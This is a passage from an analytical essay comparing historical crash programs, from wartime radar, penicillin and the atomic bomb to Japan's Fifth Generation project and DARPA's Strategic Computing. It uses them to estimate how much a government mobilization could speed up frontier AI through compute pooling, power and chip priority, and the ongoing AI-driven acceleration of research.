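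ICOT also chose parallel machines, which divide a task among many processors. Logic programming seemed to suit them, because a computer can often try several rules at once, but the two were hard to combine. Prolog, the best-known logic language, follows one rule and backtracks, or goes back to try another, if the first leads nowhere. Letting many processors do this at the same time is complicated. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) reports that ICOT therefore gave up backtracking. In its new language, the computer chose the first rule whose opening conditions held and did not go back to try the others. This made parallel machines easier to build, but programmers who needed to search through alternatives had to write the search themselves.

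ICOT built the machines, the largest with about 1,000 processors. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) reports that a theorem-proving program sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors and later settled some open problems in algebra. But all the major software ran only on ICOT's own machines. A committee organized by the ministry concluded that the results were too far from the market's needs for companies to sell within a few years. By then other manufacturers were starting to sell general-purpose parallel computers, and ICOT spent two more years rewriting its software to run on them.

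The New York Times reported in June 1992 that the computer industry had moved in a different direction from Japan's Fifth Generation project, though the project had trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, admitted in the article that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals" (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*).

Foreign scientists judged the project more kindly. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, wrote that most of them admired its vision and regarded the lack of commercially competitive hardware as its main failure. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, thought that the economic impact was probably close to zero so far, but that this was the wrong test for basic research. Garvey points out that the project never planned any commercial products. These arguments are a fair defense of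 the researchers but a less convincing one of the ministry, which had started the project to strengthen Japan's computer industry. The large long-term payoff that Bibel thought likely has not come, and logic programming is still used mainly by specialists.

### Strategic Computing

Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, praised the Japanese project at a conference in Tokyo in 1981. According to Garvey, Feigenbaum then went home and toured American universities to warn of the threat it posed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its own program partly in response to Japan. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) set out a plan to create "machine intelligence technology", estimated that the first five years would cost $600 million and called the goals achievable.

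Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put total spending at almost exactly $1 billion from 1983 to 1993. DARPA commissioned their history but never gave them complete access to its records, and it withdrew its support before they finished.

DARPA drew the program as a pyramid. Better chips would go into parallel computers, which would run software for seeing, understanding speech and reasoning. At the top were three military applications:

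- The Autonomous Land Vehicle would drive itself, for the Army.
- The Pilot's Associate would help an Air Force pilot to assess threats, revise plans and monitor the aircraft.
- Battle management systems would help Navy commanders to keep track of their forces and plan operations.

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, expected the demands of these applications to drive advances in the technology. Robert Kahn, who had conceived the program, wanted to advance the technology first and then see what applications it allowed. The plan combined both approaches without settling which should take priority. Cooper and Kahn both left in 1985, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program.

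All three applications depended on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, quotes their figures. An early medical system called MYCIN had 475 rules, which took twenty person-years to write, and DARPA wanted systems with 30,000. At that pace, each would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA hoped that better tools would speed up the writing and that a single general-purpose system could serve all the applications, but its contractors never managed to build such a system. Computers did become much faster, but expert systems could not make good use of them.

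Some parts of the program succeeded. Speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, the Navy received two useful planning systems, and DARPA's support helped show that computers with very many processors could work. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART, a logistics system, was valuable enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the program had spent on AI. But the parts never combined into the machine intelligence DARPA had promised.

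### The vehicle that lost the road

In August 1984 DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the Autonomous Land Vehicle. The agency estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need to run 10 to 100 billion instructions per second. Its computers could take up no more than 15 cubic feet and had to use less than a kilowatt. The computers of 1983 could run 30 to 40 million instructions per second, so the vehicle would need 250 to 3,300 times as much computing power as was available.

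In its first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle followed a fairly straight road for a kilometer at walking pace. By November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometers an hour and could steer around plastic trash cans. But it handled changes in the scene poorly, including shadows, patches of new asphalt, and dirt that other vehicles had carried onto the road. In the autumn, low sun glittering on pebbles in the road surface also caused problems.

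More computing power would have solved only some of these problems. One of the road-following programs assumed the ground was flat. Another could handle hills but not curves, and a third could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Faster computers would have made the third program usable, but no program worked in all conditions. As late as 1991, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who were developing their own vehicle, believed that no single vision system could handle every kind of road.

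The engineers wrote rules by hand for recognizing a road, but kept meeting scenes that the rules did not cover. They therefore lacked a workable method as well as computing power. They also had no large collection of recorded driving from which a program might have learned.

The schedule made things worse. DARPA signed contracts with most of the vision researchers months after Martin Marietta had started, and with a few only in 1986. Martin's engineers had to prepare for frequent public demonstrations, so they relied on existing equipment and on software that would pass the next test. They had little time to try the researchers' riskier ideas. General Groves had also begun building a gaseous diffusion plant before anyone had made a usable barrier for it, but he had other ways to enrich uranium. Martin's engineers had no substitute for software that could interpret a scene.

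DARPA stopped developing the vehicle soon after its November 1987 demonstration and canceled the project the following April. The first phase had cost more than $13 million. The Army had shown little interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target.

### Wrong approach, or too early?

Both AI programs may have backed the wrong methods. The best evidence comes from Carnegie Mellon, which continued its work after DARPA gave up on Martin's vehicle. In the early 1990s it built Navlab II, which used neural networks and reached 62 miles an hour on the highway. Neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules that programmers write, and Roland and Shiman note that Strategic Computing had discounted them. Another of the university's vehicles, a Honda, needed only a notebook computer. For following a highway, at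 least, a better method could make up for a lot of missing computing power.

The other reading is that the goals were sound but decades too early. *ARPA and SCI* takes this view of much of the program and traces a line from the program's vehicles to the Grand Challenge, DARPA's desert race for driverless cars in 2004 and 2005, and then to Waymo's driverless taxis. The timing roughly fits, although DARPA's figure for the computing power required was a guess. If the power of a computer of a given size doubled every 18 to 24 months, the gap that DARPA identified in 1983 would have closed between 1995 and 2006.

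Each explanation is partly right. Expert systems and logic programming gained little when fast hardware did arrive, which suggests they were the wrong methods for most of what the sponsors wanted, rather than good methods introduced too soon. But choosing neural networks in 1983 would not have produced machine intelligence within ten years either, because today's AI methods need far more computing power and data than any government could have bought then, and the necessary hardware was still decades away.

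### Would more money have helped?

| Program | Was the goal well defined? | Was there a working prototype at the start? | Would more money have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer campaign | No, since cancer is many diseases | Only for a few cancers | Probably little before the 1980s |
| Fifth Generation | Yes for the parallel machines, no for the reasoning | Prolog and small expert systems | It would mainly have bought more of the same machines |
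| Strategic Computing's vehicle | Yes, with target speeds and dates | Experimental robots about a hundred times slower than the 1985 vehicle | Somewhat, if it had paid for other methods |
| Strategic Computing's expert systems | Yes for size and speed, no for general reasoning | Yes, for narrow tasks | Probably little |

A clear goal was evidently not enough, since the vehicle had precise targets and still fell short. The prototypes were also misleading. Researchers could not learn how to treat common cancers from a drug that cleared one rare cancer, or conclude from an expert system with 475 rules that one with 30,000 would work. Early penicillin, by contrast, was already the drug that doctors needed.

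Whether more money would have helped is the least certain, because nobody tried spending on the wartime scale. As a share of the economy, Strategic Computing's average yearly budget was less than a two-hundredth of the Manhattan Project's at its peak. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 also disrupted the program. A far larger program could have hired more researchers and built more experimental computers, but it probably could not have sped up the general improvement of chips much, because a large and competitive industry was already spending heavily on that.

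Spreading the money more widely would probably have helped more than increasing it. DARPA's support for several rival designs for parallel computers was among the most successful parts of the program, but the agency was much less open to rival ideas about how a machine might learn or see. A team working on neural networks for driving would have cost a small fraction of the $13 million spent on the first phase of Martin's vehicle, and might have gotten a car to follow highways several years sooner.

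## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below compares the programs. Each factor covers the period from the decision to first use, with two exceptions. The period for penicillin ends at unrestricted sale, and the period for the whole COVID-19 response starts when researchers published the virus's sequence.

| Case | Known at the start | Decision | First working version | First use | Mass supply | Baseline and its source | Compression factor | Confidence |
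|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave radar | Long-wave radar and the magnetron worked | October 1940 | January 1941 | 1942 | About 1943–44 | Pace of earlier American long-wave sets | 1.5–3 | Low to medium |
| Proximity fuze | Principle understood, but no radio could survive firing | August 1940 | September 1941 | January 1943 | 1944 | Estimate for an ordinary military program, checked against British and German work | 2–3 | Low |
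| Natural penicillin | The drug had worked in patients | Summer 1941 | Already existed | March 1942 | 1944–45 | Estimate for companies acting alone, checked against Dutch sales in 1946 | 1.6–2.4 | Medium |
| Atabrine dosing | Drug on sale, best dose unknown | 1941 | Already existed | 1943 | By 1944 | Guess at the pace of a small research group | 2–3 | Low |
| Chloroquine | Other drugs worked against malaria | 1941 | About 1946 | After the war | After the war | Guess, because the prewar search was poorly funded | 1.6–3 | Very low |
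| Atomic bomb | Fission shown, no chain reaction yet | October 1941 | July 1945 | August 1945 | After the war | Estimate for a peacetime program, checked against British and Soviet ones | 2.1–4 | Low to medium |
| Atlas | Large rockets flew, light warhead expected | May 1954 | December 1957 | Autumn 1959 | About 1961 | Estimate at ordinary priority, checked against the earlier official plan | 1.5–1.9 | Medium |
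| Polaris | Better solid fuel, light warhead expected | December 1956 | Early 1960 | November 1960 | About 1961 | The Navy's plan of early 1957 | 1.5–1.8 | Medium to high |
| COVID-19 vaccines, whole response | mRNA method developed, no product on sale | January 2020 | November 2020 | December 2020 | Early 2021 | Estimate for step-by-step development, with the old four-year record as its upper end | 2.7–4.4 | Medium |
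| Operation Warp Speed alone | Human trials under way | May 2020 | November 2020 | December 2020 | Early 2021 | Pfizer's progress without federal development money | 1–1.4 | Low |
| Synthetic penicillin | Structure unknown | 1941 | 1957 | None in the war | None in the war | None | No gain in the war | Not applicable |
| Cancer campaign | Causes of most cancers unknown | December 1971 | No general cure | None | None | None | Not measurable | Not applicable |
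| Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing | Narrow expert systems worked | 1982 and 1983 | Main goals not reached | None | None | None | Not measurable | Not applicable |

The median speedup is a factor of about 2.3, using the midpoints of the nine measurable ranges and leaving out Warp Speed, which is part of the COVID-19 response. Atlas and Polaris have the lowest factors, and they are the two programs for which officials had written down target dates before deciding to hurry. This may be because the Cold War was less urgent than a shooting war, but the other programs' looser baselines probably also exaggerate their speedups.

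Thor, the Air Force's shorter-range missile, supports that suspicion. It took three and a half years to develop, which Air & Space Forces Magazine compares with a "traditional" cycle of eight to ten years, a factor of 2.3 to 2.9. Thor was easier to build than Atlas, but much of the difference must come from using a general rule of thumb as the baseline instead of a plan for that particular weapon.

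We can check the bomb's baseline against a larger group of countries. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) counts seven that began dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Dividing that average by the American time of 3.75 years gives a speedup factor of 1.9, slightly below the range in the table. This factor is probably too low, because the later countries had the American example to follow.

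### Which bottlenecks resisted money

In the next table, the bottlenecks that money did least to relieve come first.

| Bottleneck | Case that shows it | What shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown science | Synthetic penicillin | Very little |
| Tests that run at nature's pace | COVID-19 vaccine trials | More volunteers, overlapping phases and a severe epidemic |
| Coordination and secrecy | The ban on using the proximity fuze over land | A decision by someone with authority over everyone involved |
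| Specialized components and skilled makers | Rugged tubes for the fuze | Several manufacturers at once, and a design suited to mass production |
| Training and adoption by users | Britain's two years of radar experiments at Biggin Hill | Scientists and users working side by side |
| Plant construction | Oak Ridge and Hanford | Money, legal priority and starting before the design was finished |

When the obstacle is scientific, checking and sharing results can help more than a larger budget. British and German physicists both measured graphite's ability to slow neutrons and wrongly concluded that it would not work in a reactor. Soviet physicists got the right answer and published it in 1940. As Ord relates, the Americans later corrected the British, but the Germans never discovered their mistake and had to depend on scarce heavy water. Repeating the measurement with purer graphite would have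 cost almost nothing.

Tests can hold up a project even when it has plenty of hardware, because engineers have to work out what went wrong after a failure. The Atlas missile program had top priority and a generous budget, yet six of the eight test missiles launched in the first half of 1959 failed to meet most of their objectives. According to *The 6555th*, a history of an Air Force launch unit, this set the program back by 60 days.

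Coordination problems rank high because more money does not solve them, though a single order sometimes can. The harm from secrecy lasts longer. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that at the height of the war the government kept more than half of patent applications secret in some important fields, and in some cases 90 percent. The policy hid sensitive technology, but it also kept other inventors from building on it.

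Programs with more money could hire more technicians, but they could not increase the number of people with the rarest skills. Ord thinks the plutonium bomb would probably not have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. Users were a smaller obstacle, but they could still waste a good invention. Gross and Sampat describe how military testers misused OSRD's devices or drew the wrong conclusions from tests they had designed themselves, until the agency began sending scientists into the field with them.

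Money sped up construction the most. Ord calculates that 89 percent of the project's spending on gaseous diffusion went to building the plant. Even so, a whole economy cannot change over at once. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, puts the peak of American economic mobilization in November 1943, almost two years after Pearl Harbor, and doubts that mobilization could have gone faster.

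### What the successes had and the failures lacked

Most of the successful programs had existing science to build on, a goal that anyone could check, a single large customer and permission to waste money. Existing science mattered most. Synthetic penicillin had the same sponsor, customer and urgency as natural penicillin, and more of the sponsor's research money, but the chemistry it needed was not yet known. James Conant, Vannevar Bush's deputy, recalled that OSRD had little time for exploratory research and had to put "the basic knowledge at hand" to use.

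The other failed programs were missing more than the necessary science. None had a single large customer eager for the result. The cancer campaign also had no single goal, and Strategic Computing had little money to spare.

Some people add to the list slack in the economy, meaning idle workers and factories, but priority access to workers and materials matters more to a crash program. Slack did make the American mobilization easier to start, since unemployment was still 10.9 percent in May 1940 (Rockoff 2025, *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*). But the country was close to full employment by Pearl Harbor, and arms production soared anyway. Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft in 1940, and two leading economists calculated that the country lacked the capacity to build them, but it built about twice that many in 1944 alone.

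Gross and Sampat also list advantages OSRD had that other crises may not offer. The American economy could run at full capacity, unlike Britain's or Germany's, and the country had years of warning. The research world was also small enough for Bush and his friends to know whom to hire. They think OSRD might have failed without these advantages. Gross and Sampat recommend its methods mainly for problems where the government buys the product and controls its use. The methods may not be enough when the users are scattered or many people must change their behavior.

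Hymans suggests that experts also need enough independence to do their jobs well. Ten countries began nuclear weapons projects after 1970. When he wrote, only three had built a bomb, after about 17 years on average. Six had failed, and Iran's project was unresolved. All ten knew that a bomb was possible, so knowing that a technology is possible does not guarantee success.

He blames rulers who tried to drive their scientists with fear. In 1987 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The man expected it to take two years but was afraid to say more than one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first test run. General Groves also set harsh deadlines, but his engineers could reject a design they thought was wrong.

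Hymans admits that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure. Export controls also held back some of the later projects, although he argues that the slowdown began at least twenty years before the controls became strict. His evidence is more useful for explaining why programs fail than for predicting how much time a well-run program will save.

### How the record can mislead

Historians write more about successful programs than about failures, many of which leave little trace. Hymans's list of nuclear projects is valuable because it includes both. Ten of the 16 projects with a known outcome succeeded. Without a similar list covering all kinds of crash programs, nobody can say how often they work.

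Even the Manhattan Project, the best-known success, depended partly on luck. Ord wonders whether American scientists would have given up on plutonium if they had foreseen the flaw that ruled out a simple plutonium bomb. Finding out late may have helped them.

Governments also tend to start crash programs when a technology already looks promising, which is often when progress would have sped up anyway. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) found that new technologies usually perform badly at first and then improve fast. From 1800 to 1945, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the laser was invented in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years. If a government had started a crash program on bright lights in 1960, a historian who used the earlier pace as the baseline would have credited the program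 with a twentyfold speed-up.

Korzekwa says his sample of technologies is biased, and he thinks there is about an even chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong. The laser case is still a good reason to distrust any baseline drawn from a slow period before a breakthrough.

Judging a program against expert forecasts can also exaggerate how much it sped things up. In December 1945 Bush said he was confident that nobody would build an intercontinental missile "for a very long period of time" (quoted in Time's *A Decade of Deadly Birds*, 1964). The Soviet Union flew one within twelve years. Comparing Atlas with Bush's forecast would credit the program with time that the lighter warhead saved.

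None of the cases has a true control, and the people who ran the wartime programs wrote much of their history, as Gross and Sampat acknowledge. Some errors make the speed-up look too small, because the rival or official plan used as a baseline may already have been rushed. But a cautious forecaster should still lower the estimates somewhat, because forgotten failures, favorable memories and good timing all make crash programs look more effective than they were.

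### Did mobilization make factories more productive?

Many people credit the Second World War with making American industry more efficient. The economist Robert Gordon, whom Nintil's *Was World War II good for growth* quotes, thinks the war was perhaps the most important cause of the country's great rise in productivity between 1920 and 1970. Field disagrees. He measures total factor productivity, or output relative to the labor and capital that went into it:

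productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labor growth − 0.3 × capital growth

By this measure, manufacturing productivity rose 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948, leaving it about 9 percent lower in 1948 than in 1941. The fall was steeper during the war, at 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945 (Field 2023, *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*).

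Field blames sudden changes in what factories had to make, together with shortages, hoarding and stoppages. Rockoff recalls that when Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927, its yearly output dropped from about 1.55 million cars to 400,000 while it refitted the production line. Much of industry went through something similar during the war. Most of what workers learned about making a particular weapon also lost its value once the factory stopped making it.

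The wartime figures are uncertain because nobody knows how to compare weapons that changed so quickly. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, bomber prices had not risen, but if it was worth only two, they had risen by half. Comparing 1941 with 1948 is more reliable because both were largely peacetime years for industry. Output per hour of labor hardly changed between them, while capital grew by 6.75 percent a year, so the measured decline reflects buildings and machines that added little to peacetime output.

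Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found the opposite effect inside aircraft plants, where an extra 1 percent of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent in the average plant. The government gave orders to the plants it expected to do well, which makes it hard to tell whether orders raised productivity or followed it. Ilzetzki therefore used the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft, such as fighters or bombers, because that output depended mostly on military strategy.

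The gains over the following year were 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that had already been working close to capacity. Managers there were more likely to adopt production lines, send work to other firms and reduce absenteeism. Being short of capacity evidently gave them a reason to look for better methods.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found more mixed results in data on more than 500 military products. About half of the fall in costs came from experience making the product, and the other half from improvements over time that did not depend on how much was produced. The effect of experience varied widely between products, so a large order does not guarantee a large saving.

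These findings are compatible. A plant that makes one model of aircraft month after month can become much more productive while manufacturing as a whole becomes less productive, because so many plants are changing over or waiting for materials. A government can therefore speed up its favored project while the mobilization slows other work. If the design keeps changing, the favored project will lose some productivity too.

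### A prior range

A prior is an estimate made before looking at the details of a new case. Here, a principle is proved if experiments have shown the effect the technology depends on, even if nobody has built a useful version. The atomic bomb barely meets this definition, because by 1941 physicists had shown fission but not a chain reaction.

When the principle is already proved, the cases support a compression factor between 1.5 and 3, with a best guess of 2. A technology that was otherwise six years away would arrive in two to four years. The best guess is a little below the median of 2.3 to allow for failed programs that have been forgotten and for baselines that may overstate how long the technology would otherwise have taken. Factors above 3 are possible, but they appear in the table only for the bomb, if peacetime governments would have taken little interest in it, and for the whole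 COVID-19 response, which includes the companies' own efforts. A program also has perhaps a one in ten chance of saving no time, since states can mismanage even a known technology.

The state's own contribution may be smaller if companies are already racing, as they were when Warp Speed began.

When the principle is not proved, a reasonable range for the speedup is 1 to 1.5 times, with a best guess close to 1. Synthetic penicillin, the cancer campaign, the Fifth Generation project and Strategic Computing all missed their main goals. A simple rule for small samples, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, would give the next such program a one in six chance of meeting its main goal. That is somewhat too low, because these four were included because they fell short, so one in five is a fair guess. The money can still train people and buy equipment that prove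 useful later, but it probably won't produce the missing idea by a set date.

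## How much a mobilization could speed up frontier AI

Frontier models improve when developers use more training compute or find better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. More compute requires chips, data centers and electricity. Better algorithms require researchers, who also need a lot of compute to test their ideas in smaller experiments before risking a full training run.

The historical cases suggest a compression factor between 1.5 and 3, because the principle behind today's models is already proven. But AI companies are already racing, as the vaccine makers were when Operation Warp Speed began, and that program itself contributed a factor of only 1 to 1.4. How much a mobilization could speed up frontier AI therefore depends on what a government could add to the companies' already enormous effort.

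### Epoch AI's estimate of 2025

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how large a training run an American national project could do by the end of 2027. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. They assumed that the government would pool the companies' chips and spend the same share of GDP as the Apollo program did at its peak, which was 0.8 percent, or $244 billion a year in today's economy.

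They measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and based their prices on the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Their sum goes as follows:

| Step | Figure | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $244 billion | $244 billion |
| Share left for hardware | 0.8 | $195 billion a year |
| Three years of purchases, with a dollar buying 30 percent more each year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 | $779 billion at first-year prices |
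| Computing speed per dollar | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second | 1.71 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Length of the training run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 1.48 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Share of top speed achieved in practice | 0.4 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Gain from using less precise, 8-bit numbers | 2 | 1.18 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The result is about 5,600 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Berg and Ho put it at 10,000 times, which better matches their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That figure draws on a separate calculation from projected Nvidia sales, which would leave American buyers with the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. They estimate that a 100-day run on all of these chips would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but at the same 40 percent efficiency it would use about 1.9 × 10²⁹.

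The projected sales were about $230 billion a year, almost the same as the Apollo-sized budget. So even in 2025, the project's advantage came mostly from pooling chips that companies were going to buy anyway.

Berg and Ho concluded that the project would put training compute about two years ahead of schedule, but one year is a fairer estimate. The gain is smaller if measured from Grok 3, which was the largest known model when they wrote and had used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2025. If the largest run grew fourfold each year from there, it would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP about 15 months after the end of 2027 and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP about 19 months after. Epoch AI puts growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, a rate that would cut these gains to 8 and 12 months.

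They also estimated that pooling alone, with no new money, would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. At the usual rate of growth, that increase would take about a year.

### The power figure

Berg and Ho calculated that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. That figure looks too low. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10,200 watts, and cooling and other overheads add 10 percent, so 27 million H100s would need about 38 GW. Berg and Ho reasonably expected newer chips to do the same work with about half the electricity, which would reduce the requirement to about 18.5 GW.

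The 7.4 GW figure seems to come from again multiplying by 0.4, the share of a chip's top speed that training achieves. But a chip that spends part of its time waiting for data still draws most of its power, so the data center must be able to supply nearly all of the 18.5 GW.

Sales data support the higher number. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s would draw over 10 GW, before counting server and building overhead. At that rate, the equivalent of 27 million H100s would draw about 18 GW.

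The correction weakens the claim that electricity would not hold the project back. Berg and Ho had pointed to 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity due in 2027, which would cover the original 7.4 GW but less than half of the corrected 18.5 GW. They also assumed a single site in order to test the hardest case. The Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, one of the largest in the world, has about 1.1 GW, so a national project would have to spread its training over many sites.

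### Starting in January 2027

Private spending has since overtaken the plan. The economic research firm TS Lombard expected AI and data centers to take about 2 percent of American GDP in 2026, according to *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026). *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) used a narrower measure and put AI infrastructure at about 0.8 percent in the first quarter. It counted only data center construction, networking equipment, and computer spending above its earlier trend.

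| | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4 percent |
| Apollo at its peak | 0.8 percent |
| AI infrastructure, first quarter of 2026, narrow measure | 0.8 percent |
| AI and data centers, 2026, broad measure | 2 percent |

AI investment's share is thus at least twice the Manhattan Project's peak. It matches Apollo's peak on the narrow measure and far exceeds it on the broad one.

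Suppose the government began the same Apollo-sized program in January 2027 and bought chips for three years. If each dollar kept buying 30 percent more computing every year, the sum in the table would come to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2029. The largest known run so far is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from there, it would reach about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2029, or 2.5 × 10²⁹ if it grew fourfold. The program's own purchases would therefore leave it behind both trends. To be a year ahead of the faster one, it would have to spend about $4 trillion a year, more than an eighth of GDP.

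Pooling companies' compute looks more promising. About 15 million H100-equivalents had probably been sold worldwide by about the end of 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grows at the same rate, it will reach about 37 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025. If their share holds steady, they will have about 27 million by the end of 2026, a year before Berg and Ho expected a national project to gather that many.

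A 100-day run on all of those chips would be about 35 times as large as the trend implies for the end of 2026, a jump of more than two years' growth. It would also shut down most of the world's AI services and leave no chips for experiments. The fourfold to fivefold gain that Berg and Ho expected from pooling is a more sensible upper limit. That gain would come only once, because afterward the program could grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

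The gain from pooling may shrink if the government waits. Epoch AI notes that most AI compute is still outside the top laboratories, but they may hold a much larger share within a few years. After that, growth in their compute would depend more directly on chip production, which would be hard to speed up because the industry already invests nearly $1 trillion a year.

### What legal priority could add

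Data centers are being built fast even without a mobilization. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast that the world will add more than 50 GW of them in 2027, roughly as much as it had built in all the years up to 2024. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind the forecast. The investor Brad Gerstner expects about 25 GW, but SemiAnalysis counts more than 24 GW at just 40 sites where construction is well advanced, so his figure is probably too low.

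If the data centers are built on time, chips may become the next bottleneck. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory chips and logic chips, which do the calculating, could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. Supply is already tight enough to raise prices. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that costlier components are pushing up the price of each server rack. These higher prices account for part of the growth in cloud spending. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, the market research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to raise capital spending from $957 billion in 2026 to over $1.5 trillion in 2027.

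More government money would have the same effect. If a program raised total spending on AI chips by 30 percent while factories could make only 10 percent more, the average price would rise by 18 percent and most of the added money would be wasted on higher prices.

Legal priority can do what money can't, by moving a buyer to the front of the line. The Manhattan Project took a large share of the Army's steel and construction workers this way. The effect would differ from one input to another:

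| Input | What a government could do | Likely gain by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic chips | Divert factory capacity from phones and computers, and help to pay for new factories | Small, because new factories take years and most advanced ones are in Taiwan, outside American law |
| Memory chips | Divert supply from phones and computers | Moderate, if South Korean makers cooperate |
| Gas turbines and power plants | Put data centers first in line and shorten permits | Moderate, since turbine makers can't expand quickly either |
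| Grid connections | Speed up approvals, or take power from other users | Large at a few sites |
| Electricians and other builders | Assign Army engineers, and speed up visas | Small |

The gains in the last column are judgments, not measurements. A government could probably help most with electricity. Berg and Ho cite an estimate that power plants above 3 GW ordinarily take about five years to build, and suggest using the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first and requisition power from nearby plants. Redirecting existing power to a data center is much faster than building a new plant, but other users lose that power.

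Priority would help less with chips, because AI companies already outbid most other buyers. A government would mainly be taking chips from one AI company to give to another. Those chips also have paying users. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI models' output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their limits faster at busy times. Taking much of this capacity would cut the revenue that helps pay for new data centers.

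The crisis that started a mobilization could also reduce the supply of chips. Berg and Ho mention a war over Taiwan, which would make it harder for Nvidia to deliver them. A program formed in response might begin with fewer new chips each month than the companies were getting before.

### AI is already speeding up AI research

AI progress is also speeding up without a mobilization, because the companies use their own models to do research. METR, an organization that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying the effect. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals.

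Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an estimate based mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did earlier (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

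Outsiders cannot check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, the result surprised people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Two weeks later METR published new measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart had shown the horizon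 doubling about every four months, and that the update found some abilities still improving exponentially.

Models do less well at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Choosing which research to pursue is still partly a human job, so a mobilization would compete for a small number of experienced people, as the wartime programs did.

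### From extra compute to better models

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as dependent on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If the overall pace of progress has doubled and compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as they did. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study.

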